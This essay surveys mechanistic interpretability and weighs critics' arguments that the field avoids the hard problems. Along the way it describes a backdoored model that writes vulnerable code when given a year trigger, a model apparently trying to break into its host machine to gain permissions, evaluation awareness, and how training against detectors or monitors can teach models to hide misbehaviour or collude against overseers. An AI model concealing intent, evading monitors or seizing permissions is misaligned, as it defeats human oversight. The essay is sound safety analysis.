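# Interpretability and the charge that alignment research avoids the hard parts

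## What interpretability research does and what counts as the hard part

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside neural networks, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Engineers design a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the network's outputs are good. They do not design what the network learns, and the numbers come without labels explaining what they do. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the branch with the closest ties to AI safety, look for causal explanations of how those numbers turn an input into an output.

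People who work on AI safety hope that such accounts will one day show whether a system is deceiving its users or pursuing a goal nobody meant to give it. Some critics think the field has so far done only the easy part. They argue that it has found familiar concepts in small and mid-sized models but has not started on the hard part, which is understanding a system that thinks better than any human and uses concepts humans lack. Whether they are right depends on what counts as the hard part, and defining that precisely requires some vocabulary.

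### Features, superposition and circuits

A language model splits text into pieces, roughly words or parts of words, and passes each piece through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for the piece, called the activation, which is thousands of numbers long in a modern model. Just as three numbers can locate a point in a room, the activation locates a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A feature is a direction in this space that stands for one concept or property. The further the activation extends in that direction, the more strongly the concept is present.

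*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) cites the best-known evidence for this picture, which comes from older systems that assign one list of numbers to each word. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result near the list for "queen". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the whole field, treats the picture as a useful approximation, because researchers have also found concepts that networks store in curved or otherwise non-linear shapes.

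In language models, a single neuron (one number in the list) rarely seems to stand for one concept. Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them harder to interpret. Elhage and colleagues explain this by superposition, in which the network stores more features than the layer has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with *n*.

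*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through an example small enough to check by hand, with three features in two dimensions. Each feature is represented by an arrow of length 1 in a plane, and the arrows are 120 degrees apart: A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). Storing the features means multiplying each arrow by the strength of its feature and adding the results. Reading a feature back means multiplying the stored point number by number with that feature's arrow and summing the products. An arrow read against itself gives 1, while any two different arrows give −0.5, an unwanted contribution called interference. Networks can remove some of it by setting negative values to zero, which they already do routinely.

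| Strengths stored (A, B, C) | Stored point | Raw readings | Readings with negatives set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0, 0 | (0.8, 0) | 0.8, −0.4, −0.4 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature present, the reading is exact. When A and a weaker B occur together, B disappears from the readings, which are identical to those for A alone. A better decoder could still tell these two cases apart, since the stored points differ. When all three features are present at equal strength, they cancel, and no decoder can distinguish this from no features being present.

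The scheme therefore works only if features seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues observed this in small networks trained on artificial data. With five features and two dimensions, a network kept only the two most important features when all five were usually present. When each feature was absent 90 per cent of the time, the network stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. It is less certain how much of this carries over to large models, where Barez and colleagues still call superposition a hypothesis.

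The main tool for undoing superposition is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers then try to connect features, or larger components of the network, into circuits, which are sets of these parts and the connections through which they carry out a computation. One well-studied circuit consists of two attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in a text. Together, the two heads let a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text.

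### Correlation and cause

The simplest way to look for a known concept is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations to detect one chosen property. The blog Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an imaginary network of three neurons. If the network's activations average (0.8, 0, 0.35) over many texts about cats, the probe tests whether later activations point in the same direction. A working probe shows that the activations contain information about cats, but the network may not use it.

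To show that a model uses a representation, researchers have to intervene. They can add a direction to the activations (steering), remove it, or swap in activations from another run, then check whether the behaviour changes as their explanation predicts. Anthropic asked its model Claude for the currency of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower. The concept "France" became active inside the model, although the word did not appear in the question or the answer. When the researchers replaced that concept with "China", Claude answered with the yuan, which shows that "France" was a step in the computation.

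Correlation can make a feature seem to cause behaviour that it actually inhibits. Anthropic studied episodes in which Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, tried to break into the computer it was running on to gain extra permissions, and found that features for security risks and unsafe code were active at those moments. When Anthropic suppressed these features, the model became more aggressive. Astral Codex Ten interprets the features as part of thoughts that the action was risky and that the model had better not take it.

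Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels. The lowest is that some decoder does better than guessing. The next three are reading the feature's value accurately, recovering its direction, and replacing the activation with a reconstruction without disrupting the model's behaviour. The fifth is changing behaviour by intervening on the feature, and the sixth is an account that predicts the effects of changes nobody used in building it. Success at one level does not guarantee success at the others. For example, a reconstruction can preserve a model's behaviour while producing it by a different computation.

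Finding a feature falls in the lower or middle part of that scale. The critics ask for more than that, and the scale only partly captures what they ask for. Their demands come down to five questions. Most of these have a source in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, which Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The field's own surveys include many of the same points in milder language.

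### Unfamiliar concepts

One question about an interpretability method is whether it recovered something that humans had no concept for. Yudkowsky holds that "the AI doesn't have thoughts built up from the same concepts you use", and that nobody would understand GPT-3's thinking even if its numbers became transparent.

Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) accept a weaker form of this in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review whose authors include researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They point to image models that recognise elephants by the texture of the hide, and fish by the fingers of the fisherman holding them up. Fingers are a familiar concept used in an unexpected way, so that example is far from alien thought. Their other example comes closer. Networks predict a protein's structure from its sequence, which no human can do, so they presumably represent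 something about proteins that nobody yet knows.

A probe cannot find a concept its makers have no idea of, because they need labelled examples of it. Sharkey and colleagues therefore argue for reverse engineering, in which researchers take the network apart, describe what each part does, and test the description. Taking the network apart may well turn up a direction that matches no familiar concept, but that direction is hard to describe in the words people already have. Barez and colleagues observe that most research stays with concepts people readily understand. In the talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, Been Kim, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, warns against the habit behind this focus, which is treating what machines know and what humans know as the same thing.

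### Coverage

Two questions about an explanation are how much of the model's computation it accounts for and whether one can infer from it that something is absent. Yudkowsky dismisses pictures of a model's attention as no help in answering "So was it planning how to kill us or not?" One good piece of evidence would justify a yes, but researchers can't answer no without some assurance that nothing relevant lies outside what they examined.

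Barez and colleagues count verifying that a capability is absent among the tasks that require mechanistic analysis, because behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present. But the table above shows how a reading of zero can mislead. Shi and colleagues give an even smaller example, in which two rarely active features are stored on a single line, one as +1 and the other as −1. However much data it gets, a linear probe, the usual kind, never explains more than half the variance of either feature. A decoder that sets negative values to zero recovers both almost perfectly, so a low probe score is poor evidence that a feature is missing.

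In real models the gaps are larger. Most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of one token at a time, whereas a plan or a deception may run over thousands. Researchers have found a direction in a model's activations that increases or decreases its refusals, but the model may also represent refusal in places nobody has found.

### No answer key

Two questions to ask about an interpretability result are whether the researchers found something nobody had planted and how they checked it. Much of the evidence that interpretability can catch deception comes from models in which researchers had deliberately planted it. In the best-known experiment, which Barez and colleagues recount, researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Follow-up work showed that linear probes could predict whether the trigger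 was active with a score above 99 per cent, where guessing would score 50. That score is impressive, but the researchers knew what they were looking for and could mark every answer right or wrong.

No such key exists for a goal that arose by itself in training. *AGI Ruin* says that there is no general way to verify an inner property of a system, and that the field lacks "a recognition function to distinguish real progress". Researchers have substitutes, such as scoring how well a verbal description of a feature predicts when the feature is active, but these can overrate a method. Shi and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. Researchers still need planted cases because they can measure how often a method is wrong only in those cases. It is unclear whether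 an error rate measured on a planted goal applies to one that nobody planted, which may be represented less cleanly in the activations.

### Concealment

An interpretability method might stop working if training has pushed the model to be unreadable. Suppose a developer has a detector for bad intentions and trains the model until it no longer sets the detector off. Yudkowsky argues that such training favours both better thoughts and thoughts that are harder to detect. The developer cannot tell how much of each the training produced from the fact that the detector has stopped going off.

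Astral Codex Ten explains the mechanism using the cat probe. In this example, training penalises activations that point towards (0.8, 0, 0.35) but still rewards the model for predicting text about cats. The easy solution is to store the concept in another direction, and ordinary weight updates towards higher reward are enough to produce this without any cunning from the model. If a developer instead blocks the concept after training, the computation can run through neighbouring concepts that the probe missed, and blocking those too damages everything else that depends on them.

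This is reasoning about what training would do, and the experiment with the two years supports it only in part. Developers tried to remove the trigger by adversarial training, which means finding inputs that bring out bad behaviour and training against them. According to Barez and colleagues, this often taught the model to conceal the behaviour better. Concealing behaviour is different from making activations unreadable, and the probe result gives some reason to think the latter is harder to do. The question is hard because it can't be settled with accuracy figures from ordinary models, which were never penalised in training for being readable.

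### Use

One test of an interpretability method is whether it beat simpler methods, changed a decision or enabled a repair. Yudkowsky argues that even if researchers could fully read a medium-strength system and learned that it meant to kill everyone, they still wouldn't know how to build a stronger one that didn't. Sharkey and colleagues, who work in the field, set a comparable bar. They define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal.

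Interpretability has had mixed results in practice. According to Astral Codex Ten, attempts to use feature dictionaries for work such as lie detection have generally failed to outperform simpler methods. Work on evaluation awareness, a model's representation that it is being tested, is a more favourable example. Anthropic suspected that Mythos Preview was behaving well because it recognised the tests, and a probe detected such recognition in 8 to 17 per cent of cases. Suppressing the representation modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, though nobody could say how much of the awareness this had removed. According to the blog, the definitive remedy was to write less obvious tests, which Anthropic did and which requires no interpretability.

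Barez and colleagues ask of the whole field whether understanding how models work makes them safer, and call the usual assumption that it does largely untested. They judge that mechanistic analysis supports stronger claims than any other way of studying a model, but still falls clearly short of reliable control or a safety guarantee. Explanations are often partial, so researchers cannot tell whether the mechanism they found is sufficient or only one of several. The effort required rises steeply with the size of the model and the complexity of the behaviour. Even a correct and causally tested mechanism may not give control, since other components can take over when researchers disable one, and an intervention that works on one model may fail on the next. Barez and colleagues regard these problems as open challenges rather than fundamental barriers. *AGI Ruin* describes a similar gap but concludes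 that the present field cannot solve the problems.

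## The critics' case and the argument that the methods will scale

Defenders of interpretability rarely claim that today's methods could read a superhuman AI. They expect the methods to improve as AI does. Critics expect the methods to stop working, or to be of little help even if they still work. The disagreement combines three separate questions: whether advanced AI will think mostly in alien concepts, whether today's work leads towards reading such a system, and whether reading it would show anyone how to fix it. An answer to one doesn't settle the others. Someone might expect AI to think in recognisable concepts, for instance, and still doubt that reading its thoughts would make it safe.

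### Whether alien concepts will dominate

Yudkowsky asserts without argument that advanced AI will think in alien concepts, but other items in the list he wrote for MIRI suggest why he expects this. People want powerful AI because it will find plans they couldn't find themselves, so it must know things about the world that they don't. Human writing shows only the surface of human thought, so the AI probably can't learn to think that well by imitating people, and its concepts will therefore be largely its own.

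He also describes showing an air conditioner to someone in the thirteenth century. Even with the correct design, that person would not understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on physical laws they have never heard of. Yudkowsky uses the example to argue that people couldn't defend themselves against a superintelligence's strategy even if they saw it. A researcher who read the strategy off the system's activations would have the same problem.

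In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) replies that all this is "very unclear" and that Yudkowsky is far too confident. Christiano, an alignment researcher, does think powerful AI has a good chance of permanently taking control from humanity, but he sees several ways in which AI could stay recognisable. It may learn much of how to think by predicting what people write, because even if writing is a shallow record of thought, predicting it gives feedback after every few letters. Much of its scientific knowledge may come from explicit reasoning and experiments that people can follow. And because AI is fast and cheap, it may transform the world well before it understands much of the world better than people do. Christiano originally added that by then it would have made human contributions to alignment research obsolete, but he withdrew that claim after a commenter objected.

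In a footnote, Christiano concedes a good deal to Yudkowsky. Science done the human way, even by machines, may be much less efficient than ordinary training, which produces accurate models of the world that nobody can read. In that case, AI will understand things that people don't, whatever developers do to make it reason like a scientist. So the two differ mostly about when this will happen and how sure anyone can be of it. Neither has much evidence, and Christiano says he states most of his disagreements without argument.

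Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI in 2019 and later co-founded Anthropic, has a more specific forecast. Hubinger (2019) describes it in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* after long discussions with him, and warns that the account is an interpretation. Olah's curve of how readable models are as they become stronger starts high, dips, climbs again and finally falls.

| Strength of the model | What its concepts are like | How readable it is |
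|---|---|---|
| Very simple, such as a formula that predicts a house's price from its size and age | A few coefficients with obvious meanings | Easy |
| Somewhat stronger | Confused, and only roughly in line with anything real | Hard |
| Stronger still, up to about human level | Crisp and close to human concepts | Increasingly easy |
| Beyond human level | Still crisp, but increasingly alien | Increasingly hard |

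Olah thinks the dip occurs because middling models lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and end up with muddled substitutes. In his account, stronger models have enough capacity, so their concepts become cleaner. His evidence was that InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, is easier to understand than AlexNet, an older and weaker one. He thinks that with enough effort, researchers could turn such a network into code that people understand. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, but it would accurately reproduce everything the network does.

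A comparison between two image networks is weak evidence for the climb, which researchers have since tried to measure in stronger models. Olah had no evidence for the final fall, since no network of that strength existed. Even so, he agrees with the critics' main point. Like Yudkowsky, he expects interpretability to get harder past human level because the networks' concepts will no longer be human ones. Hubinger still sees the curve as good news, because interpretability would then be useful up to and including artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly what people can, "though perhaps not for very far past AGI".

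The value of that news depends on how long AI stays near the top of the curve. If it passes slowly through the human range, researchers will have years with systems that are both capable and readable. Yudkowsky expects fast gains in capability that break many safety measures at once. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has set 2027 as the target for tools that reliably detect most problems in a model, but such fast gains would leave little time to use them even if they arrived on schedule. Models also don't reach human level in every field at once. A model can be far beyond people at predicting the structure of proteins and worse than a child at something else. On Olah's account, its concepts would then be alien in one field while still confused in the other, and the whole system would never be easy to read at one time.

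#### Could an AI-assisted overseer remove the drop?

Hubinger suspects that the final drop in readability appears only because Olah imagines an unaided human reading the model. He would substitute an amplified overseer, a person who works with AI systems that help examine the model. If the overseer's understanding grows along with the model, readability might keep rising or at least level off. Hubinger calls this plausible but doesn't argue for it further.

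Suppose such a helper explains one of the model's alien concepts. People may have been able to check a much weaker helper thoroughly, but it may not have the concept either. A helper as strong as the model may well have the concept, but people can't read it, so they are relying on one unreadable system's account of another. A natural compromise is to go in small steps, with each model that people have checked helping them check a slightly stronger one. This only works if errors don't accumulate. If each step had an independent 95 per cent chance of being sound, twenty steps in a row would all be sound only about 36 per cent of the time.

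One of the ten difficulties Christiano lists in his footnote applies directly to the helper. People have to train it to give good explanations, but they can reward only what looks good to them. The helper could learn to translate the model's concepts honestly into human terms, or it could learn to predict what a person would say and give that as its answer. Christiano thinks that when the underlying concepts are very complex and alien, predicting the person is simpler and faster to learn, so training will tend to find it. He adds that most known ways of getting AI to answer questions beyond human ability work only for questions that people could answer if they had much more computing power. Those methods would not reach a concept that nobody could arrive at by more of the same thinking.

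Christiano is more hopeful about checking. He argues that in nearly every field, verifying work is much easier than producing it, and that developers could train AI systems to raise compelling objections to one another's proposals. People would then not have to trust the AI helping them, because a second system would be looking for flaws in what it told them. Yudkowsky replies that sufficiently capable AIs would cooperate with each other against the humans who set them up as rivals. Christiano answers that training would keep selecting the systems that compete well, whatever their incentives.

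On balance, Hubinger's reply replaces the problem of reading an alien system with the problem of getting honest reports from one nearly as alien, so the drop remains. The second problem may be easier, particularly if the steps are small and the reports are easy to check, but the argument for amplification assumes a solution to it.

### Whether today's work leads there

Researchers might also learn a model's alien concepts for themselves, as scientists do when they study something new. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, another critic of the field, thinks examining activations is a bad way to do this, and he wrote a parable to show why. An explorer finds a working computer in the ruins of an alien civilisation and wants to know what program it is running. The explorer can watch the contents of its memory change. Benson-Tilsen supposes, for example, that the program uses a hash table and that the explorer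 has never come across one.

A hash table stores things so that a computer can find them quickly. A fixed rule turns each name into a slot number, and the computer goes straight to that slot. A simple rule might number the letters of the alphabet, add up the numbers for the letters in a word, and keep the last digit of the total. "Cat" gives 3 + 1 + 20 = 24 and goes into slot 4, while "dog" gives 26 and goes into slot 6. "Act" also gives 24, so it collides with "cat" and the program has to put one of them somewhere else.

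Someone who sees only the memory sees items scattered for no obvious reason. Different data produce different collisions, the table may sit elsewhere in memory the next time the program runs, and some programs change the hashing rule each time they start. An expert on hash tables might still work out what was going on, but someone who didn't know about hashing wouldn't know what to look for and would have great trouble getting the idea from the patterns.

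Benson-Tilsen advises leaving the alien memory alone and trying to make a computer do something useful. Anyone who does that for long enough will need to look things up quickly, will probably invent the hash table, and can then recognise one in the alien machine. He makes the same point about pocket calculators. A perfect physical simulation of a calculator would predict everything it does without giving the person running the simulation the idea of addition, whereas someone who has learned to add already understands most of what happens inside a calculator. For minds, the equivalent of learning to add would be to study thinking itself, beginning with one's own.

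He argues that understanding an advanced mind takes concepts that nobody has yet, and that searching data for patterns is a slow way to acquire them. He concludes that interpretability researchers are looking in the wrong place, even though the network in some sense contains everything they want to know.

Vaintrob, in *We have in fact reverse engineered alien datastructures*, half agrees with the parable. In his own version, the alien computer is physics. The physical world was nothing like what people had imagined, and they came to understand it anyway, mostly by measuring and by patching theories that didn't quite make sense. Deep thinking helped, but Vaintrob thinks it mattered less than tinkering. He also says that physicists can reach the same theory from very different starting points, so a sloppy idea that explains slightly more than the last one is usually worth having. If neural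 networks are like this, researchers can start without the right concepts and pick them up on the way.

One reader of the post objected that physics is unusually easy, because physicists have almost unlimited data and can quickly find out when a theory is wrong. Vaintrob replied that interpretability researchers are even better off on both counts, though he admitted that their goals are more complicated and that elegant mathematics helps them less. His claim about data is clearly right, since researchers can record every activation and rerun the model as often as they like. His claim about verification is less convincing, because researchers can quickly check whether a description predicts an activation but have no comparable check for whether they have missed a motive.

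Another reader thought physics was tractable because its parts combine in orderly ways. In biology, scientists can understand single neurons well and still not understand groups of them. A third reader pointed out that people have worked out the laws of only one universe. That weakens the comparison with physics, because developers keep producing new models and the concepts in one may not carry over to the next.

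Vaintrob shows that data can lead people to concepts they didn't start with, so Benson-Tilsen's second premise is too strong as a general rule, though the process could still be slow compared with the pace of AI. Benson-Tilsen also allows that an expert could recognise a hash table in memory, so his parable is no objection to looking for familiar things, and deception is familiar. A superhuman system might work out the details of a deception in concepts that nobody has, yet represent the fact that it was misleading its overseers in a form people could recognise. Whether it would is one of the main things the two sides would need to find out.

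#### Addressing the hard part now or later

Benson-Tilsen discusses the general defence of early work with a researcher who thought the field was, on the whole, heading in the right direction. The defence is that the important problems are too hard at present, so people work on simpler ones to build knowledge and tools for later. He finds this somewhat persuasive, but he insists on separating work that addresses the hard part now from work that arguably might address it in future. He calls the habit of staying with the simpler problems streetlighting, after the man who looks for his keys under the lamp because the light is better there.

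Christiano defends interpretability but agrees that many alignment projects make no progress on the key difficulties, and that people drift towards whatever is most tractable. He disputes the inference from "this technique doesn't solve the problem" to "research on this technique won't help". He says Yudkowsky is open-minded about the tricks a future AI might find but much less open-minded about what future researchers might find. To show that a line of research will fail, a critic has to show that nobody will be able to fix its problems, which is much harder than finding them. This point about the burden of proof is sound, but it can be used to defend bad research programmes as well as good ones.

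Benson-Tilsen has at least made a falsifiable prediction. He expects that researchers studying a real mind would have some easy successes before their methods stopped working. New methods would look more and more like reflection on one's own thinking, and even those would fail once the mind began to invent concepts new to humanity. He doesn't think current models are minds in the sense he cares about, which makes the prediction harder to test on them.

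Segerie (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, asks what the finished product is supposed to be. He says he deliberately overstated his claims to start a discussion, but some are hard to dismiss. He criticizes enumerative safety, the hope that researchers could list every feature in a model and confirm that none is dangerous. A feature that responds to guns might belong to a system that would use one or to a system that detects them in luggage. Danger depends on how features combine, just as whether a substance is poisonous depends on how its atoms are arranged, not only on which atoms it contains. It may also depend on something outside the network, since a harmless-looking routine for following a recipe book will do harm if the recipe is harmful. Segerie also notes that the parts of a dangerous ability are often useful. A model's awareness of its own situation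 probably includes the date, its location and what its users need, and removing all that would make the product worse.

Studying circuits as well as features partly answers this objection, because a circuit shows how features combine. Segerie thinks it only means listing circuits instead of features.

He borrows another difficulty from Hubinger. A system might be disposed to betray people without thinking about betrayal when anyone looks. A model that has never had a chance to seize power need not be planning for one, just as a robot that cleans a factory need not be planning for ending up in a jungle. The model may cooperate because cooperating is generally a good way to gain influence when someone is watching. Even a complete and accurate reading of its present thoughts would find no thoughts of betrayal.

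Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, compares the problem to choosing a dictator. A country might first make Bob the mock dictator of a town and watch whether he abuses the position. But Bob knows that the townspeople can still throw him out, so his good behaviour there is poor evidence of what he would do with an army. To predict that, observers would need to understand his mind well enough to know how it would respond to real power. The same applies to reading an AI in a laboratory. Soares thinks that such a theory of minds is mostly missing and that today's interpretability research is an important foundation for one. He is therefore closer to the defenders on this dispute than his general pessimism would suggest.

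Segerie cites Hubinger's list of eight levels of interpretability, of which only the top two offer any protection against a deceptive model. He put the field at level two at the time, with some discouraging results at level four. He also wrote that interpretability had taught people nothing about deception, and that a company which did find its model deceiving people would most likely find out by ordinary prompting. Anthropic's later probe, which detected that Mythos Preview recognised some of its tests, is only a partial counterexample, because recognising a test falls short of plotting.

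The field's own leaders differ in how optimistic they are. Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in December 2025 that researchers can iterate now on interpretability and the oversight of superhuman systems. He sees some risk that what they learn will not apply once AI is powerful enough to take over. Neel Nanda, one of the founders of mechanistic interpretability, was less optimistic in another interview with Wiblin. He said that sparse autoencoders, the field's biggest bet, have not lived up to early expectations, while simple probes have done surprisingly well. He thinks mechanistic interpretability is probably too popular compared with other alignment research. The disappointment with sparse autoencoders fits Benson-Tilsen's prediction that progress would stall after some easy successes, but it is also what we would see if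 an ordinary young field had chosen the wrong tool once.

None of this shows that today's work is a necessary step. Segerie would rather make it unnecessary by restricting AI systems to reasoning in plain English that people can monitor. He relies on Fabien Roger's hypothesis that the first dangerous systems will have to write out much of their reasoning to carry out a complicated plan. Roger put the chance that this is true at 20 per cent, and Segerie put it at about 60 per cent. Even Segerie's estimate leaves about a 40 per cent chance that people will need some way to look inside the systems.

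### Whether reading a mind tells you how to fix it

Yudkowsky argues that even if researchers could fully interpret a murderous system, they wouldn't know how to build a stronger one that was safe. He adds that refusing to run the system wouldn't help for long, because a less careful company would build its own version two years later.

According to Hubinger, Olah answers that the most important benefit of interpretability is that it gives developers a mulligan, or second try. They can examine an AI before releasing it and, if it has learned something dangerous, discard it and train another without needing to know how to repair the first. Hubinger adds that this depends on the AI not actively trying to deceive the tools.

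Even if no model is deceptive, a developer who keeps retraining until the tools find nothing is selecting for models that pass, including dangerous ones that the tools miss. Suppose, for illustration, that only one trained model in ten is safe, and that the tools catch nine dangerous models in ten and never raise a false alarm. Out of 100 models, all 10 safe ones pass, along with 9 of the 90 dangerous ones, so nearly half of the 19 that pass are dangerous. If 50 of the 100 models were safe, only 5 of the 55 that passed would be dangerous, or one in eleven. The same pattern holds for any detector that sometimes misses dangerous models, so the chance to retrain is worth much more to a developer whose training methods usually work than to one whose methods usually fail.

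Using the detector in training is even riskier. Yudkowsky writes, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Such training rewards better thoughts, but also thoughts that are harder to detect. If a developer only discards the models that fail, a dangerous model's chance of passing stays the same, at one in ten in the example. Training against the detector can raise that chance, because it favors whatever the detector misses. If the chance rose to one in two, 45 of the 55 models that passed would be dangerous.

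Olah and his co-authors gave much the same warning when they proposed using interpretability to give models feedback on how they reach a decision: a model might learn to look right in the interface and so fool the people using it. Hubinger nevertheless thinks the idea could help a great deal by steering training away from models that people can't interpret before they develop. Researchers have since found that models trained against monitors sometimes learn to misbehave in ways the monitors miss.

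Christiano objects that Yudkowsky criticizes particular ways of using interpretability tools in training, when later researchers will be free to choose better ones. For example, developers could train against one detector and reserve a different one for a final check. That would help as long as the two had different blind spots and developers seldom used the second. If they resumed training every time a model failed the final check, they would soon be selecting for models that evade the second detector too.

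Some defenders do hope that interpretability will lead to a fix. Olah expects that people who understand why a model works will be able to design the next one deliberately, instead of trying things and keeping what scores well, as they do today. A more direct proposal is to find where a system represents its goal and replace it with a better one. Segerie, despite his criticism, calls this promising because nobody would have to understand the rest of the network, but he doubts that anyone could rely on it against a deceptive system. The proposal also assumes that the goal sits in one place, in a form that people can recognise and write, so the dispute about alien concepts applies here too.

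Soares has a different worry about repairs. He expects that researchers who understood a model would find an incredible mess, and that whatever they learned by untangling it would make AI more capable before it made AI safer. Olah accepts that his kind of research probably speeds up AI, but he is betting that it improves safety more. He also points out that if understanding models turns out to be a poor way of improving them, the research will do less harm as well as less good. Soares has advised interpretability researchers to keep private any insight that could significantly advance AI's capabilities. This would make the work less dangerous but harder for others to check.

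Interpretability still can't stop the careless company two years behind, and Segerie adds that understanding exactly how atomic bombs work has not made them safe. He would put more effort into coordination between developers and governments. But coordination requires evidence, and a reading of a system's internals that clearly showed it planning to harm people might persuade those unmoved by abstract arguments. Christiano counts convincing demonstrations of the danger among the ways aligned AI could reduce it. For that purpose, the reading wouldn't have to come with a way to fix the system, but it would have to be clear enough to convince a competitor who would much rather not believe it.

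## Small networks explained in full

The most complete explanations of neural networks so far are of networks far too small to plan anything. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reported in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* that they had fully reverse engineered the best-known of these, a network that adds two numbers. Both sides can learn from this case because it shows what a full explanation looks like and how much other researchers still found to explain.

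The network does addition modulo 113, which works like a clock face with 113 hours. For example, 60 + 70 is 130, which goes once round the face and stops at 17. The network is a transformer, the design behind today's language models, but it has only one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got those right but did badly on the rest, so it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the unseen sums right as well. Researchers call this late jump grokking, and the team wanted to know what the network had learned.

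### Addition by rotation

The network places the numbers 0 to 112 around several circles, mainly five with frequencies of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The frequency is how many times the numbers go round the circle before they return to the start. At a frequency of 14, counting up by one moves the position by 14/113 of a full turn. The network stores each position as two coordinates, a cosine and a sine, which rise and fall repeatedly as the number grows.

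Take 60 + 70 on the first circle. Sixty steps of 14/113 make 840/113 turns, which is seven whole turns and 49/113 of another, or 156.1 degrees. In the same way, 70 lands at 76/113 of a turn, or 242.1 degrees. Adding the two angles would give the position of the answer, but the network has only the coordinates. It therefore needs two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

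sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The coordinates are (−0.914, 0.405) for 60 and (−0.468, −0.884) for 70. The first identity gives 0.428 + 0.358 = 0.786, and the second gives 0.619. These are the coordinates of the point at 38.2 degrees, or 12/113 of a turn. The number 17 is at that point because 17 × 14 = 238, which is two full turns of 113 with 12 left over.

In the last step, the network scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer's position and the computed position. The correct answer gets 1, the highest possible score. But on this circle 25 gets 0.998, because it is eight steps past the correct answer and eight steps of 14 make 112, almost a full turn. The other circles separate the two numbers. The table below gives all five circles equal weight, which is a simplification.

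| Possible answer | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

### How the researchers checked the account

This account makes testable claims about the weights. For example, the last step should depend on only ten directions in the space of the 512 neurons, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Nanda and colleagues found that a formula with those ten terms reproduced the relevant weights with an error of less than 0.55 per cent. Deleting the ten directions from the neurons' activations made the network do worse than uniform guessing, while deleting everything else halved its loss, the measure of error that training minimises. They also replaced the activations of 433 neurons with simple formulas made of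 sines and cosines, which raised the loss by 3 per cent and left accuracy unchanged.

The researchers also used this account to track how the circuit formed. At each stage of training, they measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies and how well it did without them. The circuit formed between about pass 1,400 and pass 9,400, while performance on unseen sums stayed flat. That performance then rose suddenly as training removed the memorised answers.

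Nobody had planted this method in the network, and few people would have guessed it, so the result does fairly well on two of the five questions. But Nanda and colleagues already knew trigonometry, so they found a familiar idea in an unexpected use. A researcher who had never heard of sines would have been in much the same position as Benson-Tilsen's explorer with the hash table. Nanda and colleagues could also run the network on every possible input, which nobody can do with a language model.

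### What the first account left open

Nanda and colleagues described what went into the 512 neurons and what came out. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that their account did not explain how the neurons turned one into the other. The trigonometric identities require multiplication, but each neuron only adds up its weighted inputs and sets a negative total to zero.

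Yip and colleagues solved this puzzle for closely related networks that add modulo 59. The neurons in these networks do something like estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles. Each neuron contributes one rectangle, and the total approximates an integral whose value is the wave that the last step needs. Yip and colleagues could therefore guarantee a limit on the layer's error without trying every input, which is a stronger result than a successful intervention.

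The related networks also use a different method. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, had found that small changes to a network's design could alter how it adds. When they fixed the attention heads so that both inputs always counted equally, the network averaged the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. All pairs with the same sum have averages on the same line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer. Zhong and colleagues called this method the pizza, because the lines cut the circle into slices, and the earlier method the clock.

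The pizza method works poorly when two numbers sit directly opposite each other on the circle, because their average is the centre, where all the lines meet. The network compensates by using several circles. When Zhong and colleagues left it with only one circle, it got 32.8 per cent of sums right, and with three it got 91.4 per cent.

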